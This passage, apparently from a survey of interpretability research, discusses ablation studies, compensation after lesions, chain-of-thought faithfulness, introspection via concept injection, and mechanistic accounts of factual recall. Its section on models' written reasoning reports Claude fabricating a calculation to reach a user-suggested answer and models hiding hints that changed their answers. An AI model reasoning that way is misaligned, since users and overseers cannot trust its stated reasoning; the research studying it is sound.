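In ten models, AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units, choosing either language units or the same number of random units, and compared the damage. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool" without its top 1% of language units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" without a random 1% of units. Ablating 0.125% of units lowered performance on three sets of language tests by 0.8 standard deviations when they were language units and by 0.1 when they were random.

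These results do not show a dissociation between language and other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, and so fails any task given in words. The type of lesion may be partly responsible, because setting one number in the running vector to zero erases the contributions of many components at once.

Hanna and colleagues offer a more sceptical explanation. They suspect that the localiser found outlier units, whose activations can be up to 20 times larger than those of other units in the same layer. Even storing these values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. The ranking formula gives some protection against selecting outliers, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its $t$ unchanged. But random sets would rarely contain many outliers, so if the language set did contain many, the comparison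 was unfair.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) added a control for this in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They located units for 67 features of English grammar in seven models by contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. Units located from separate halves of the sentence pairs overlapped by 63–95%, depending on the feature. When they randomly relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was only about 1%. If the method only found outliers, it would have found the same ones in both halves regardless of the labels.

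Ablating the top 1% of units for a feature lowered accuracy on that feature by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Average drops for individual models ranged from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek, so the evidence for some models is much weaker than the overall average implies. Accuracy did not fall most on the features with the most consistent units.

Localisers for reasoning have given less consistent results. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried two, one contrasting hard with easy arithmetic and the other contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised units in only some models. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues extended the search to 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Ablating the selected units did not reliably do more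 damage than ablating random ones. On a mathematics test, ablating the units that had responded least did the most damage. Ablating the arithmetic units also harmed performance on all three false-belief tests more than ablating the false-belief units did.

The false-belief localiser used ten stories of each type, which may be too few for a model with hundreds of thousands of units. A unit can also respond to a contrast without affecting the model's answer, just as a probe can read information that the model doesn't use.

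### Evidence for a double dissociation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's answer. They used pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each feed-forward neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two problems by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They did this for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

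They then patched the neurons for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, such as arithmetic and logic, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Neurons patched | Drop on other tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
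| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

This is a double dissociation, because each domain's neurons mattered more for its own tasks than for the others. Task difficulty can't easily explain it, since the intact models' average accuracy was between 81% and 85% in every domain. The lesioned models' written answers also differed as expected. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their reasoning, while those without the physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

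Patching could have produced some of the separation. The sums 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same grammar, so a grammar neuron would have nearly the same activation for both, and swapping one value for the other would do little even if the model needed that neuron to read the sum. Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean ablation, which makes this explanation less likely. Another concern is that seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks used the same template. The researchers found that similar meanings in the prompts did not fully explain the shared neurons. GPT-2, which represents word meanings but couldn't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else.

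Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain. Plaut's network is a reason for caution, because damage to different parts of a network can affect different tasks even if those parts are not modules for the tasks. Hanna and colleagues had also found a less clear division in smaller models. They located circuits for five tasks about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that involved reasoning or knowledge. On a scale where 1 means identical, the median overlap was 0.15 between two circuits for linguistic form and 0.11 between a circuit for linguistic form and one for reasoning or knowledge. Yet a circuit for one task could usually perform other tasks in its own group better than those in the other group, so circuits that share few connections may still do similar work.

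Other researchers have found selectivity on a finer scale. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared neurons for ordinary grammar, which depends on how phrases fit together, with neurons for artificial rules that depend only on word order. Lesions were mostly selective in English and Italian, but less so in Japanese and in some of the smaller models. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), lesions modelled on types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, could isolate functions such as grammatical fluency, but the patterns of impairment were highly entangled. The localisation method also matters. When Wu and colleagues looked for language-specific neurons, ranking the neurons differently reversed the asymmetry between languages in the effects of ablation.

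### Separating memorised text from reasoning

Researchers can also lesion a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire tried to remove a model's ability to recite its training text without harming its reasoning. Their main language model was OLMo-2 7B, whose training data are public. They tested for memorisation by giving the model 64 tokens of a training passage and checking whether it produced the next 48.

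Merullo and colleagues separated the weights by curvature, which measures how sharply a model's loss rises when its weights move in a given direction. Earlier researchers had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues realised that directions serving only one memorised example should have low curvature when averaged over many passages. Suppose one such direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another direction has a curvature of 1 for every passage. The first averages 0.01 and the second averages 1.

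To estimate the averages, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and wrote each feed-forward weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}$$

Here $v_j$ is a direction in the activations entering the matrix, $u_i$ is a direction in the gradients at its output, and $C_{ij}$ is the weight on that pair. The gradients measure how the loss responds to changes in the output. The estimated curvature of each pair is $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of the gradients along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ measures the strength of the activations along $v_j$. The researchers kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total curvature, and deleted the rest.

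Recordings from the intact model supported the idea. At the input to the feed-forward part of layer 22, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature were 23.1% more active on memorised text than on other text. The 10% with the highest curvature were 26% more active on the other text.

After the deletion, the model recited much less memorised text. BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that learns what to remove from examples, was about as good at suppressing the passages it was given, but the new edit suppressed far more memorised text outside those passages and did less harm to the model's general ability to predict text. The model could still reason logically and answer questions whose relevant facts were in the prompt, but it got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from its weights.

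The edit therefore harmed arithmetic as well as recitation, so it didn't separate memorisation from reasoning as people usually understand them. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall depend on narrowly used directions in the weights, even when the model hasn't memorised the particular sum. But this is a single dissociation, and arithmetic might suffer more than logic from almost any damage because every digit has to be right. There is some evidence for their explanation, since tasks that activated the deleted components more strongly tended to lose more performance. An edit that harmed logic and spared recitation would be a stronger test.

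### Compensation after damage

In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues reported that zebra finches stopped singing normally when researchers suddenly silenced one brain region, but recovered their song after permanent damage to the same region. The birds could evidently sing without it. According to Hu and colleagues, the results differ because sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits that normally receive the region's signals.

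Ablation in a language model is more like sudden silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the other parts can't learn to compensate. Retraining the model after the ablation would be closer to the birds' recovery. Later parts of a model can still compensate immediately, because they compute their outputs from the running vector, which the ablation changes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so encourages backups to develop.

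Suppose an attention layer normally adds 3 to the score for "Paris". If later layers add 2 more than usual when it is ablated, the final score falls by only 1. A researcher who measured only the final score would underestimate the layer's normal contribution. McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. If an ablation makes that token less likely, these layers may lower its score less, which would look like repair even though nothing had taken over the missing function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied the same kind of compensation after ablating single attention heads, and found that it was partial and varied between inputs.

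Layers also counteract one another in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what successive layers add to the running vector. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Each layer's correction grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the previous layer's contribution. This may help explain why researchers often have to add such large vectors to steer a model, since the next layer can cancel part of what they add.

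A lesion can therefore have little effect because other parts compensate, or a large effect because the loss disturbs parts that were otherwise working normally. Finding where information is stored may not tell researchers where to change it. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments on a GPT model in which middle layers carried factual information, but editing those layers did not reliably change the facts.

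A second lesion can reveal compensation that the first one concealed. In an experiment on mice that Hu and colleagues describe, neurons on both sides of the brain were active while a mouse waited to make a movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each side could evidently restore the other.

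### Designing a more informative lesion

A random control is most useful if it resembles the selected units in everything except the property under test, including their layers and the size of their activations. Otherwise, removing the selected units may cause more damage simply because their activations are larger or they are closer to the output. The comparison between CMR-like heads and random heads had a similar weakness.

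Researchers can also vary the amount of damage and test several tasks at each level. If the harder of two tasks always fails first, wherever the lesion is, the tasks may differ only in how much damage it takes to disrupt them. If the order in which they fail depends on the lesion's location, a single shared resource cannot explain the results. Even then, the system may not divide its work into the tasks the experimenter chose. When Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording removed transistors from a simulated microprocessor, they found some that only one video game needed, although no transistor is specifically for that game.

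The most informative lesions test a prediction about what happens between the damaged part and the output. Suppose a researcher thinks that an attention head carries the subject's number from "keys" to the position where the model will produce "is" or "are". If the researcher patches in the head's activation from the same sentence with "key", a probe at that position should detect a singular subject in the layers after the head but still detect a plural one in the layers before it. The model should also be as likely as before to produce a verb. If it stops producing verbs, the head does something else, or the patch has disturbed more than the subject's number.

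## What models report about their own processing

A researcher who wants to know how someone did a sum can ask them. Language models also answer such questions, and many write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Psychologists have long argued about how far to trust what people say about their own thinking, and their experiments give good reasons to check a model's account against other evidence.

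### How people explain their own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented an experiment to passers-by as a consumer survey. Fifty-two people examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have influenced them when the interviewer asked about it directly.

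Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some people may have denied being influenced to avoid looking foolish. Another of their experiments is less open to that objection. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the same effect.

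People who had the experience therefore gave the same account as people who were only guessing. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes what. Such theories are often right, so people can explain their behaviour correctly without having observed the process behind it.

A more dramatic example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the brain's two hemispheres to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once, so that only his left hemisphere received the image of a chicken claw and only his right hemisphere received the image of a snowy scene. He then chose matching pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech,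 had not received the image of the snow. He explained the shovel by saying that you need one to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, observe that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article but had no research programme that built on it. To build on it, their own group had asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people failed to notice, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

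### Reports made during a task

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports, arguing that people can accurately report information they are attending to, provided they say it aloud while doing the task. Someone multiplying 27 by 4 might say "seven fours are twenty-eight, eight, carry two". Speaking aloud can slow the person down but should leave the steps much the same. Ericsson and Simon were partly discussing a different kind of report from Nisbett and Wilson, although *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience* (Hurlburt, 1990) treats their dispute as typical of the polarised debate about introspection.

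Reports become less reliable when the experimenter waits too long, because people forget the steps and fill the gaps. Asking for reasons also makes reports less reliable, because people then have to work out an explanation. Some steps never reach attention, so the person doing the multiplication can't say how they retrieved "twenty-eight". Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that their studies, which questioned people seconds or minutes after a process, did not rule out accurate reports from people interrupted during it.

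### The written reasoning of language models

In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by following how its features influence one another. They found two sets of features working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in school, and a model trained on many explanations of addition can describe it without using it.

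In the same project, researchers found a case in which the steps Claude wrote before its answer were misleading. They gave Claude a calculation with a cosine that it could not work out, and suggested an answer. Claude wrote down a value for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the traced circuit showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find a value that would lead to it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes this as Claude faking its logic to agree with a user, although the circuit alone can't establish that Claude intended to deceive.

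A written explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can rarely trace a whole circuit, so they usually test faithfulness much as Nisbett and Wilson tested people's explanations, by introducing an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, the models gave reasons based on the merits of the options.

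In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

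Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" Some models answered yes to both and argued for each answer, which suggests that a preference for one answer had shaped the argument. The researchers reported a rate of 13% for this behavior in GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

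The two Claude figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Chen's group counted omissions among cases where something had demonstrably changed the answer, while Arcuschin's group counted one kind of contradiction among all question pairs. Neither figure measures the share of a model's reasoning that is unfaithful in ordinary use, and both describe models that newer ones have replaced.

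A chain of thought is closer to thinking aloud than to explaining an answer afterwards. Each written step becomes part of the context, so later steps can depend on it, and a model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out steps. But training rewards reasoning text mainly for leading to good answers, and even a chain of thought that the model needs to reach an answer can omit something that influenced that answer. The chain of thought is itself behaviour, so researchers have to explain how the model produced it, just as they do for the answer.

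### What would count as introspection

To test introspection, researchers need to know something about the model's internal state independently of its report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report. One is that the report must be accurate, which rules out Claude's account of its addition. Another is that it must depend causally on the state it describes. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer fails this condition if it learned the sentence in training and would say the same whatever its architecture.

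The third condition is that the influence must be internal. A model that has mentioned the sea in every sentence could conclude from its own text that it is preoccupied with the sea, but anyone reading the text could do the same. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, and complete the sentence with "love" because of the stimulation. The answer would be true and would depend on the internal state, but the model would not have registered anything about itself.

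Another approach tests whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider does. In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour on simple tasks. These models predicted it better than other models trained on the same record of that behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson's readers failed a comparable test, since people who had not read the description of the crib gave the same answers. However, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that studies which train a model to report on itself show what training can induce. The training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general ability.

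### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey created internal states that a model could not guess from general knowledge. He found a direction for the word "dust" by recording the model's activations on "Tell me about dust" just before it answered and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the "dust" direction to its running vectors, as in steering. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement excluded responses in which the model could have learned the answer by reading its own output.

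Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so a model's true false-alarm rate is very probably below 3%. With a weak injection, the model usually reported nothing, and with a very strong one, the concept dominated its response or the text was garbled. In one case, after an injection of "ocean", it said that it detected no thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

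The 20% figure may be slightly too high because it comes from the best of many combinations of layer and strength. But Opus 4.1 scored 18% in 50 trials with a modified prompt, which let it talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. This prompt also tested whether the model claimed detection only because doing so let it mention the injected word. Abstract nouns such as "justice" were easiest to identify. Models that had only been through pretraining gave many false alarms and showed no net ability to detect injected concepts.

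In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that answer, it tended to accept the word as intended. The experiment resembles the one with swapped photographs, but the model rejected the substitution more readily than most people did. Its judgement depended partly on earlier activations, so the injection could make it wrongly report that it had intended the word.

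### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

One simpler explanation for the detection results is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. That control is weaker than it looks. Suppose an injection adds the same amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of "yes" for every question:

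$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \delta$$

With $\delta = 4$, a question that normally gets a yes 1% of the time would get one 36% of the time. For a question with an obvious answer, the rate might rise only from 0.01% to 0.5%, which someone who read only the model's sampled answers could easily miss. The injection would also make the concept's name more likely after the "yes", so this explanation could hold even when the model identifies the concept correctly.

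Researchers working on open models can measure these probabilities directly. *Introspection or entropy?* compares the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on unrelated factual questions, and argues that current open models do not meet the conditions for introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found better evidence of detection. They injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Both detected a substantial share of the injections and gave no false alarms, although Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama only 50. At some layers, the affirmative answers still looked like a bias created by the prompt.

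The models were worse at identifying what had been injected. They often detected something and then guessed a common word, especially "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to its content. If so, part of the report is based on the model's state and the rest is confabulated, as when the patient correctly reported pointing to a shovel and then invented the reason.

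Even accurate detection might not be introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* grants that models detect injections, but asks whether they represent their own state or only react to an irregularity and describe it. For example, an injection could make the prompt seem improbable, and the model might report this as a strange thought. Researchers can test this by making the input unusual without directly altering the activations. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), models that reproduced the detection result could not reliably tell such changes to the text from direct changes to their activations. Lindsey's models could copy a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over it, so the injection had not made them misread the sentence. But they could have named the concept without recognising it as part of their own processing.

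A low success rate may also underestimate what a model has detected. In *Latent Introspection*, a 32-billion-parameter open model denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection in the middle layers that weakened before the output. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in models might work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected also rose, from 0.62 to 1.05 bits. Generic noise could not produce that result, but identification was far from complete, since perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits.

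Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found detection without false positives across varied prompts. Detection was strongest when the model answered in the assistant role it had learned in later training. That training can also suppress reports of detection. *Latent Introspection* cites an experiment in which ablating the directions involved in refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. This does not rule out the possibility that ablation made the model more likely to say yes whether or not there was anything to detect. Adding about 2.7 to the log-odds of a yes would raise a detection rate of 10.8% to about 64%, and a false-positive rate of 0.5% to about 7%. A small set of control trials could easily show no false positives even if the true rate were 0.5%.

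Training on the task has a larger effect. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to identify injected concepts that had not appeared in its training examples. Another group trained a Qwen model that reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% identification, with no false positives. Success on new concepts shows that the models did not just memorise a list. They could still have learned to recognise the disturbance that an injection causes, which would do little to explain an ordinary answer.

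In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Alternative explanations accounted for much of the apparent introspection in open models. Shiller allows that the leading companies' models may differ, but outsiders can't check by injecting concepts into them, so he argues that researchers with access have to supply the evidence.

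### Which internal states a model can report

Ericsson and Simon expected people to report what they were attending to and little else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study from July 2026, proposes a similar division in Claude between what the model can report and what it can't. The researchers used the J-lens to find, for each word, a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

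In one demonstration, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply." As the model wrote the numbers from one to five, the J-lens showed words about the task's progress, such as "halfway" and "done", and words about introspection, such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". Claude did not report on its processing, so there was nothing to check for accuracy. The words about introspection could also have appeared because the prompt mentioned it. In the study's tests, mentioning a concept sometimes activated it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. The demonstration is evidence that a model can represent more than it writes, but it does not show that Claude examined its own activations.

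The researchers obtained stronger evidence by changing what the model reported. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, the model named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

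They then took fuller representations of each concept and split them in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest, scaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%, so most of a concept's representation had almost no influence on the report. Some of the J-space's advantage is built into the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

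A model can use one internal representation of a piece of information to perform a task and another to answer questions about that information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and when they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

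## From separate findings to a mechanistic explanation

Researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and found a representation that Claude uses when it names a language but apparently not when it writes in one. They did not explain how Claude recognises Spanish or how it chooses the next Spanish word. Studies that use probes, lesions or steering usually leave similar questions unanswered.

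In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of parts whose activities are organised to produce a phenomenon. Someone who jams the wheels of a mechanical cash register one at a time can learn which ones it needs for addition. To explain how the register adds, they would also have to say what each wheel does and in what order the wheels turn.

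### What localisation leaves out

Vilas and colleagues argue that many interpretability studies identify parts of a network but don't explain how they work. Researchers find a neuron that affects the output without saying what operation it performs, or they map a circuit without breaking its work into steps. Craver warned in 2006 that words such as "encode" and "represent" can hide this gap, because they name an activity without describing how it happens.

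Neuroscientists had the same problem with speech. They had long known which brain circuits process it, but they understood what each circuit does much better once they had proposed the steps the task requires and could look for them. The physical properties of a circuit can also rule out some proposed steps. Vilas and colleagues conclude that top-down work, which starts with the task, and bottom-up work, which starts with the parts, must constrain each other.

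Vilas and colleagues see whole-brain wiring projects as a warning against working only from the bottom up. Supporters of these projects, such as the Human Connectome Project, expected that regularities in a detailed map would eventually reveal how the brain produces cognition. Vilas and colleagues endorse a later verdict that such efforts "overpromised and underdelivered", because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one cognitive function and because nobody can explore such a large map without assumptions about which parts and functions to look at. Interpretability researchers have a far better map, because it includes the strength of every connection, but they still face both problems.

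### Factual recall at every level

Vilas and colleagues illustrate their approach with factual recall, such as a model's completing "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They first define the task. A fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an attribute, and a domain $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of such facts. The task is to complete a triple whose last part is missing:

$$(\text{France}, \text{capital}, ?) \;\rightarrow\; (\text{France}, \text{capital}, \text{Paris}) \in \mathcal{D}$$

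A model that copies "Paris" from earlier in its context gives the right answer without recalling anything, so the prompts have to rule this out. The definition also counts only true answers, but Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, points out that a model's stored associations may be false. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia fails the task, but it may be using the same process that gives Paris for France, and a good explanation should cover both.

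The next level is a procedure. Vilas and colleagues propose one called attribute extraction, adapted from work by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues. The subject raises the scores of everything associated with France, and the relation raises the scores of capitals. The subject and relation together may add a further boost. The model sums the scores and outputs the highest, as in this example with invented numbers:

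| Candidate | Boost from "France" | Boost from "capital" | Boost from both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| euro | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rival procedure could store "France, capital" as a single entry and look up the answer directly, which would leave only the joint boost. Both procedures produce "Paris", but their errors should differ. Under attribute extraction, losing the boost from "capital" should shift the model's answers towards other facts about France, while losing the boost from "France" should shift them towards other capitals. Direct lookup does not predict either pattern.

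Between the procedure and its implementation, Vilas and colleagues add a level for the basic operations from which a system builds its procedures. Their candidate for the boosting step is a key-value memory, in which a key detects a pattern and a paired value supplies the associated information. A simple feed-forward layer can be written in this form:

$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_i g(k_i \cdot h)\, v_i$$

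Here $h$ is the token's running vector, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the weights into and out of neuron $i$, and $g$ is the nonlinear function. If $k_i$ matches the vector for "France" and $v_i$ raises the scores of "Paris" and "French", the neuron works as one entry in the memory.

Being able to write the layer this way is no evidence that it works as a memory, because the formula fits every layer of this type. Beckmann makes a related point about matrix multiplication. One can read it as combining many inputs into each output, or as letting each input retrieve a stored row of weights, and the arithmetic is identical. To separate the two readings, Beckmann suggests measuring how far each output feature $k$ depends on a single input feature:

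$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

The ratio is the largest single input's share of an output's total weight. An output that gets 90% of its weight from one input scores 0.9, which suggests recall, while one that draws equally on ten inputs scores 0.1, which suggests combination. Beckmann proposes the ratio as a starting point, and it is not yet known whether trained models divide neatly into high and low scores.

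The last level is the location in the network. Both feed-forward and attention layers can implement key-value memories. Vilas and colleagues hypothesize that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's attributes at the subject's own tokens. If so, some neurons in those layers should both respond strongly to "France" and raise the scores of words associated with France. The hypothesis would be doubtful if these neurons raised the scores of unrelated words, or if an untrained network showed the pattern just as clearly.

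A large model has so many neurons that a few will respond to "France" and make "Paris" a more likely answer by chance. Researchers can reduce these chance matches by selecting neurons for their response to "France" before looking at what those neurons output. They can also study cases where the model fails to name a country's capital. If the model never learned the capital, no neuron should promote the right answer. If it knows the capital but an awkward prompt prevents it from answering, neurons should still promote the right answer at the country's name, but this effect should not reach the output.

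### Finding a fact and changing it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known warning about localisation. It tests causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers had used to find where models store facts. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few layers at a time, and the places where this brings "Seattle" back seem to hold the fact.

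ROME, an editing method, changes a feed-forward layer that its developers chose using averaged tracing results. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predicted editing success for individual facts, using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located more strongly there, with a correlation of −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

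Those percentages make the result look more surprising than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

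Hase and colleagues suggest that information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where a fact passes during processing, but doesn't necessarily show where to edit it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers misdescribed what the feed-forward layers do because nobody had set out the steps from prompt to answer.

Later work gives their diagnosis some support. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) divides recall into two steps. In the lookup step, feed-forward layers add an athlete's sport to the vectors for the athlete's name. In the extraction step, other components carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer. To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to read the sport and noted the layers where it rapidly became easier to read. They then retrained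 selected parts of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to name the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat the other methods by more than 40%. Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the layers identified by causal tracing recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models edited in the lookup layers. The tracing-based edits were easier to reverse because the early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly, as Guo and colleagues found using probes.

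The advantage depended on the task. When the researchers changed every athlete in one sport to golf, most methods did about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one of the editing tasks. The results support Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing. They also show that knowing which step a component performs can sometimes help a researcher choose a better place to edit.

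### Five principles applied to the capital of France

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from separate findings to a mechanism. The first is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For factual recall, the unit could be a whole layer, a single neuron or a direction across many neurons. Suppose a researcher patches a handful of "France" neurons with their activations from a prompt about Japan. If this changes the answer as much as patching the entire layer, the neurons are a reasonable unit for this fact.

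The second principle is to check whether the model uses the information a probe finds. A probe might read "Paris" from the vector for "France" even when the prompt is about the country's currency. The researcher could delete the direction the probe relies on and see whether the model can still name the capital. If it can, it must be getting the answer from another source.

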